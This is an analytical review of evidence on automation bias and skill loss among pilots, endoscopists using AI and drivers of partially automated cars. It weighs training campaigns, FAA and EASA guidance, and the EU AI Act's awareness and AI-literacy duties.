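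Inattention and skill loss may be linked, though surveys usually treat them separately. Casner and colleagues also tracked the pilots' thoughts, as Casner and Schooler had done before. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors once the flight computer was off (a correlation of 0.56). One explanation is that pilots stay in practice at navigating by following the computer's work in their heads. If so, watching closely would protect their skills as well as help them catch the computer's mistakes, and they could do it without the airline's permission. But a correlation from 16 people is very uncertain, with a plausible range from about 0.1 to 0.8, and some pilots may be less careful at everything. People also find it hard to keep watching closely.

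### Doctors who still practised

The endoscopists whom Vaishya and Vaish cite were allowed to work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

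In the second period the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without AI, which is far more unaided work than most airline pilots get. If the AI did cause the drop, that much regular practice was not enough to prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If that happened here, the doctors may not have lost any skill in the ordinary sense. They would need to pay more attention, and more practice would not necessarily make them do so.

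The AI may also not be the cause. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might find fewer growths with or without AI, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, they found growths in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than before it was introduced. Something else may have changed, such as the patients or the pace of work, or the doctors may have looked less carefully and the AI made up only part of the difference.

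This was the only study the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found with direct evidence that AI causes doctors to lose skills. A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors.

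The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The Norwegian doctors also worked for a whole period without AI after losing it, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, the concern would be greatest for hospitals that alternate, even though alternating looks like a sensible way to keep doctors in practice.

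The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in its 2019 guidelines, two years before the Polish centres introduced AI. Neither study recorded whether the doctors knew of the warning, or whether those who knew searched more carefully when working without AI.

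## Campaigns, training programmes and legal duties to inform

The endoscopists' guideline warned a whole profession. Regulators and lawmakers have also tried to warn pilots, drivers and companies that use AI. Efforts on this scale seldom leave an uninformed group for comparison, so their supporters usually compare outcomes before and after. The most impressive claimed result is the fall in US airline crashes from the late 1990s.

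### The airline crash rate

Some advocates of driver training point to the airlines as proof that education works. In their account, the US crash rate fell steeply in the 1960s, as radar and jet engines arrived, and then levelled off. It did not drop at once when regulators required terrain warnings in 1974 or collision warnings in 1993. Advanced autopilots appeared in 1983 and had spread to about half the fleet by 1996, but the rate stayed the same. It fell towards zero only in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The advocates say cockpits, regulations and the supply of pilots hardly changed in those years, while training changed a great deal, as airlines began teaching pilots about automation and its effects on them.

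This training did much more than tell pilots about the risks. Pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement got "turn-it-off training". The "pilot not flying" became the "pilot monitoring", with a more active job and techniques for doing it. So even if training accounts for all of the improvement in the crash rate, that doesn't show that telling people about a risk is enough.

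It probably doesn't deserve all the credit, because regulations and cockpits also changed. In 1997, commuter flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats moved into the same regulatory category as the large airlines, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* reports that the commuter airlines' accident rate fell until it roughly matched that of the jets. Airlines also adopted a newer kind of terrain warning system, called TAWS. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no crew had ever unknowingly flown an aircraft with a working TAWS into the ground.

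The argument is also inconsistent in its standards for equipment and education. Under it, a warning system should cut crashes as soon as regulators require it, but training can take several years to have an effect. Airlines need time to fit equipment and replace old aircraft, so the collision warnings required in 1993 could also have contributed to a fall that began a few years later.

The government, manufacturers, airlines and unions set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 safety projects. The projects included training in human factors and automation, as well as changes to aircraft design, maintenance and cockpit procedures. The Flight Safety Foundation put the total reduction in the risk of fatal accidents at 73%. Analysts reached that figure by estimating how far each project could have reduced the risk of each past accident,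 giving more weight to severe accidents, and then tracking how much of the work airlines had carried out. The figure therefore depends heavily on the analysts' judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of automation training from that of the other projects.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also credits several causes. In *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), it attributes an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008 to CAST, new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". From the late 1990s, airline staff could also report their own mistakes through programmes that promised not to punish them. Information from voluntary programmes later showed, for example, that pilots were becoming desensitised to TAWS alerts they thought were mistaken, and CAST found ways to reduce false alerts. The FAA had reason to praise its own programmes, but the changes it lists were real.

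It lists four causes that these efforts almost eliminated: weather, wind shear, unfinished checklists and flying into terrain. Knowing about over-reliance might help with checklists, as it might have helped the crew who forgot to set their wing flaps in 1988, but it can't do much about wind shear.

Chance may exaggerate the fall as well. CAST began after an unusually bad run, with 13 major fatal accidents and 841 deaths between July 1994 and January 1997, and a run like that tends to give way to more normal years whatever anyone does. (CAST's analysts reduced this problem by using the ten years from 1987 to 1996 as their baseline.)

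Training could still have helped. In 1994 the NTSB found monitoring errors in 31 of the 37 airline accidents it reviewed, so there were many such errors for training to prevent. The before-and-after argument lacks two comparisons that could help show whether it did. If airlines introduced the training at different times, researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. They could also check whether crashes involving confusion about automation fell faster than crashes from other causes.

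It is also unclear how much airlines taught about monitoring. For *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), auditors from the US transport department's Office of Inspector General visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered it in lessons on cockpit leadership and decision-making, but a 2014 industry report had found that such lessons gave little guidance on managing attention among competing tasks. If training had taught a generation of pilots to monitor well, the plans would probably have mentioned monitoring more often.

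### Official advice on flying by hand

Regulators have mostly tried to inform airlines about skill loss, since airlines control how much practice pilots get. The FAA issued *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low and to emphasise manual flying in training.

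Three years later, the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not determined whether the alert had led to more manual flying. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but nobody had industry-wide data to confirm this, and only two of the nine airlines had analysed how often their own pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these told its pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy looks much like what the FAA had asked for, but the airline's managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

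Simulator sessions did not clearly make up for the lost practice. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who examined others for the FAA said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Like the pilots in IATA's survey who feared flight data monitoring, they had good reason to avoid practising while being assessed.

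In a later alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA gave much more specific advice. It urged airlines to let crews hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and to let them switch off the flight director as well as the autopilot. It warned against blanket rules, such as never flying by hand at night, and against quotas of manual hours that lack scientific support. The alert lists Casner and colleagues' study of Boeing 747 pilots as related guidance. Practice without the flight director is closer to what those pilots lacked.

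The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) goes further on the mental side of flying. It treats manual flying as a combination of thinking, physical control and communication, and includes flying without the moving map or the flight computer. It cautions that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar that they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and suggests unexpected ones instead, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. The document is only advice, but a rule published in 2013, which airlines had to follow from 2019, requires simulator training in manual departures and arrivals and in coping with unreliable airspeed readings.

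European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA's revision of a 2013 bulletin, shows that airlines in Europe still differ on manual flying. Some require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA accepts that constant automation may erode skill, but it wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots can practise on passenger flights, and to watch flight data for any increase in deviations. This is a sensible way to weigh the benefit of practice against its risk, provided that airlines don't use the data to reprimand individual pilots.

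None of this advice came with a measurement of pilots' skill before and after. The audit shows that policies can make deskilling worse even when officials are aware of the problem, but it predates the more detailed guidance, so it can't show whether that guidance worked better.

### Reaching drivers

Safety campaigns often count what they hand out. By early 2009 the Flight Safety Foundation had distributed more than 40,000 tool kits on approach and landing accidents and held 30 workshops. Fewer than half of jet accidents had recently occurred during approach or landing, for the first time in recent memory, and the foundation hoped its work had contributed to this improvement. But that share can also fall because other accidents have become more common, and we can't tell from the number of tool kits which pilots opened one.

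Drivers are harder to reach than pilots, whose employers can send them on courses. Many also have serious misconceptions about automation. In a 2018 survey, about 70% of drivers believed that autonomous cars were already on sale, and 11% said they would consider taking a nap, reading a newspaper or watching a film with a highway driving system switched on. Information could clearly help these drivers. But the results of earlier driver education are less encouraging. American teenagers who took high-school driving courses did not seem to crash less often than those who didn't, perhaps because aggression and alcohol caused most of their crashes and more driving practice didn't reduce either.

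Several governments now want drivers to learn about automation. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 China's Ministry of Public Security responded to fatal crashes by issuing guidelines that require carmakers to run training programmes for users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends that driver education cover misuse, over-reliance and what the systems can and cannot do. NHTSA treats consumer education as a core safety consideration. Britain's transport department has suggested teaching users of automated lane-keeping through lessons inside the car, demonstrations at the point of sale, online courses and simulators. But Wang and colleagues observe that there is still no widely agreed standard for what such training should contain.

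Requiring a company to offer training doesn't make drivers complete it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety tested whether drivers would complete training voluntarily. Participants thought they were trying out a prototype electric car. The researchers asked them to use its partial automation on the route but did not tell them to use the training. Half could watch a video while parked, and the other half were invited to play short interactive messages at set points along the way. Everyone found a flip-book on the passenger seat.

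More than 80% of the drivers offered the interactive training completed most or all of it, and most of them appeared to pay attention. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using it than the video or the flip-book. Afterwards, however, 66% to 74% of participants said they would use each type of training if they found it in a rental car. Because these answers varied so little between formats that people had used quite differently, a survey alone would have been a poor guide to which one to build.

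The method of delivery seems to matter a good deal. Drivers in the foundation's focus groups said they learned mainly by trial and error, and they rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff, although 52% of drivers in an insurer's earlier survey had said they would like to learn about a new car at the dealership. The foundation acknowledges that its results may not carry over to ordinary driving. The researchers chose a route with light traffic and started the messages only where they judged it safe, which would be difficult to arrange for every road. They also measured whether drivers engaged with the training, but not whether it made them watch the road more closely.

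An invented example shows why both reach and effect matter. Suppose that 20% of drivers complete a course that halves their long glances away from the road, and that half of this effect lasts. If these drivers were like everyone else to begin with, then

fleet-wide reduction = share completing × initial reduction × share of the effect that lasts

which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

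| Drivers completing the course | Initial cut in their long glances | Share of the effect that lasts | Fleet-wide reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A lesson that eliminated long glances would only double the benefit, as would one whose effect never faded. Quadrupling the number of people who complete an ordinary lesson would increase the benefit more than either. The AAA Foundation's completion rate suggests that such an increase is possible in favourable conditions, at least for training built into the car.

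The effect also depends on who completes the course. If the 20% who complete it make half as many long glances as other drivers, the fleet-wide reduction falls from 5% to just under 3%. If they make twice as many, it rises to about 8%. Voluntary courses may well attract careful drivers, but cars with attention monitors could offer the lesson to the drivers who look away most. A 5% cut in long glances would not necessarily mean 5% fewer crashes, because some glances are much more dangerous than others.

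### Making knowledge a condition of use

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of automated systems. Developers would have to explain their systems clearly, and organisations or governments might have to require users to qualify, or to requalify when a system changes. Such a requirement would ensure that training reaches everyone who uses the system.

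Carmakers do not currently do anything like this. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its automatic steering might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could read a summary of the changes, but the update included no training or test. NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy worked in April 2024.

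A test would not have stopped every driver who misused such a system. The man who died at Mountain View would probably have passed an examination on Autopilot's limits, and Tesla's president knew the rules he was breaking. A qualification can ensure that people knew something on the day of the test. It is most justified where people do not know what their system does, which is common when software changes.

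Kahn and colleagues give the Boeing 737 Max as an example of such a change. Boeing's design philosophy gave pilots final authority over the aircraft, whereas Airbus set limits that pilots could not exceed. Boeing then added software called MCAS to help keep the Max stable and prevent stalls, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The NTSB found that when the software activated unintentionally, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would.

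Kahn and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should keep to a consistent design philosophy and tell existing users about any departure from it. That seems right, but these pilots were mainly struggling against software they had learned too little about, rather than with automation bias. Warning them about trusting machines too much would not have helped.

The third recommendation is that organisations regularly review their policies on automated systems as the technology changes. The airline that allowed hand-flying only in conditions its pilots rarely met illustrates the need for this. Kahn and colleagues base all three recommendations on case studies, which can show how accidents happened but not how many a qualification test or a policy review would prevent. They also conclude that a poor interface can mislead even highly trained pilots, which suggests that the first recommendation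 is not enough on its own.

### The EU's duty to make overseers aware

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to stay aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much. The Act's term for this tendency is "automation bias", and the duty applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

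Article 4 is broader and requires providers, and the organisations that use their systems, to do their best to ensure that staff dealing with AI have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The level required depends partly on the staff's experience and training and on how the organisation uses the system. Article 4 does not mention automation bias, so a company could teach its staff to write good prompts and say little about checking the answers.

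Article 4 took effect in February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk duties, including Article 14, were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed replacing companies' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy.

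A duty to make people aware of risks is hard to enforce because an inspector can't observe awareness. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen or that an employee has a certificate, but such records don't ensure attention. Google's commuters signed forms promising to pay attention and then did not. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness, which is easier to check than awareness itself, but the provider can also more easily satisfy that requirement with a paragraph that nobody reads.

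Aviation inspectors have had the same difficulty. FAA inspectors told the DOT Office of Inspector General that they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring beyond listening to what pilots called out during a flight. Industry experts thought examiners could do better, for instance by testing whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a drift from the flight path. The auditors recommended that the FAA develop measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate pilots. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training. For AI, reliance drills with planted errors could provide such a measure, and a regulator would learn more from the results than from training records.

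The duty could also shift blame onto overseers. A company that has warned an employee about automation bias can say after a mistake that the employee knew better. Many participants in Beckers and colleagues' study blamed the driver in the story for similar reasons. But people who have been warned still follow a good deal of wrong advice, so having received a warning is poor evidence that someone could have caught a particular error.

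In the law's defence, Article 14 requires more than awareness. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it, and much of that depends on how the provider designs the system. The Act also requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. On this reading, awareness complements good design, and the overseer shares responsibility with the provider and the organisation. This defence holds as long as regulators examine the design as closely as the training records, because an overseer with 30 seconds per case and no access to the underlying evidence can't do much with a warning, even if he remembers it well.

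The few experiments that combine instruction with changes to the interface support using the two together, but only for some changes. Skitka and her colleagues' "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect, but accuracy cues helped physicians who had already taken a course on AI. DeGuzman and Donmez's experiment could not compare a lesson with an attention monitor, because every driver had the monitor. Researchers would need to give some drivers only the lesson, some only the monitor, some both and some neither.
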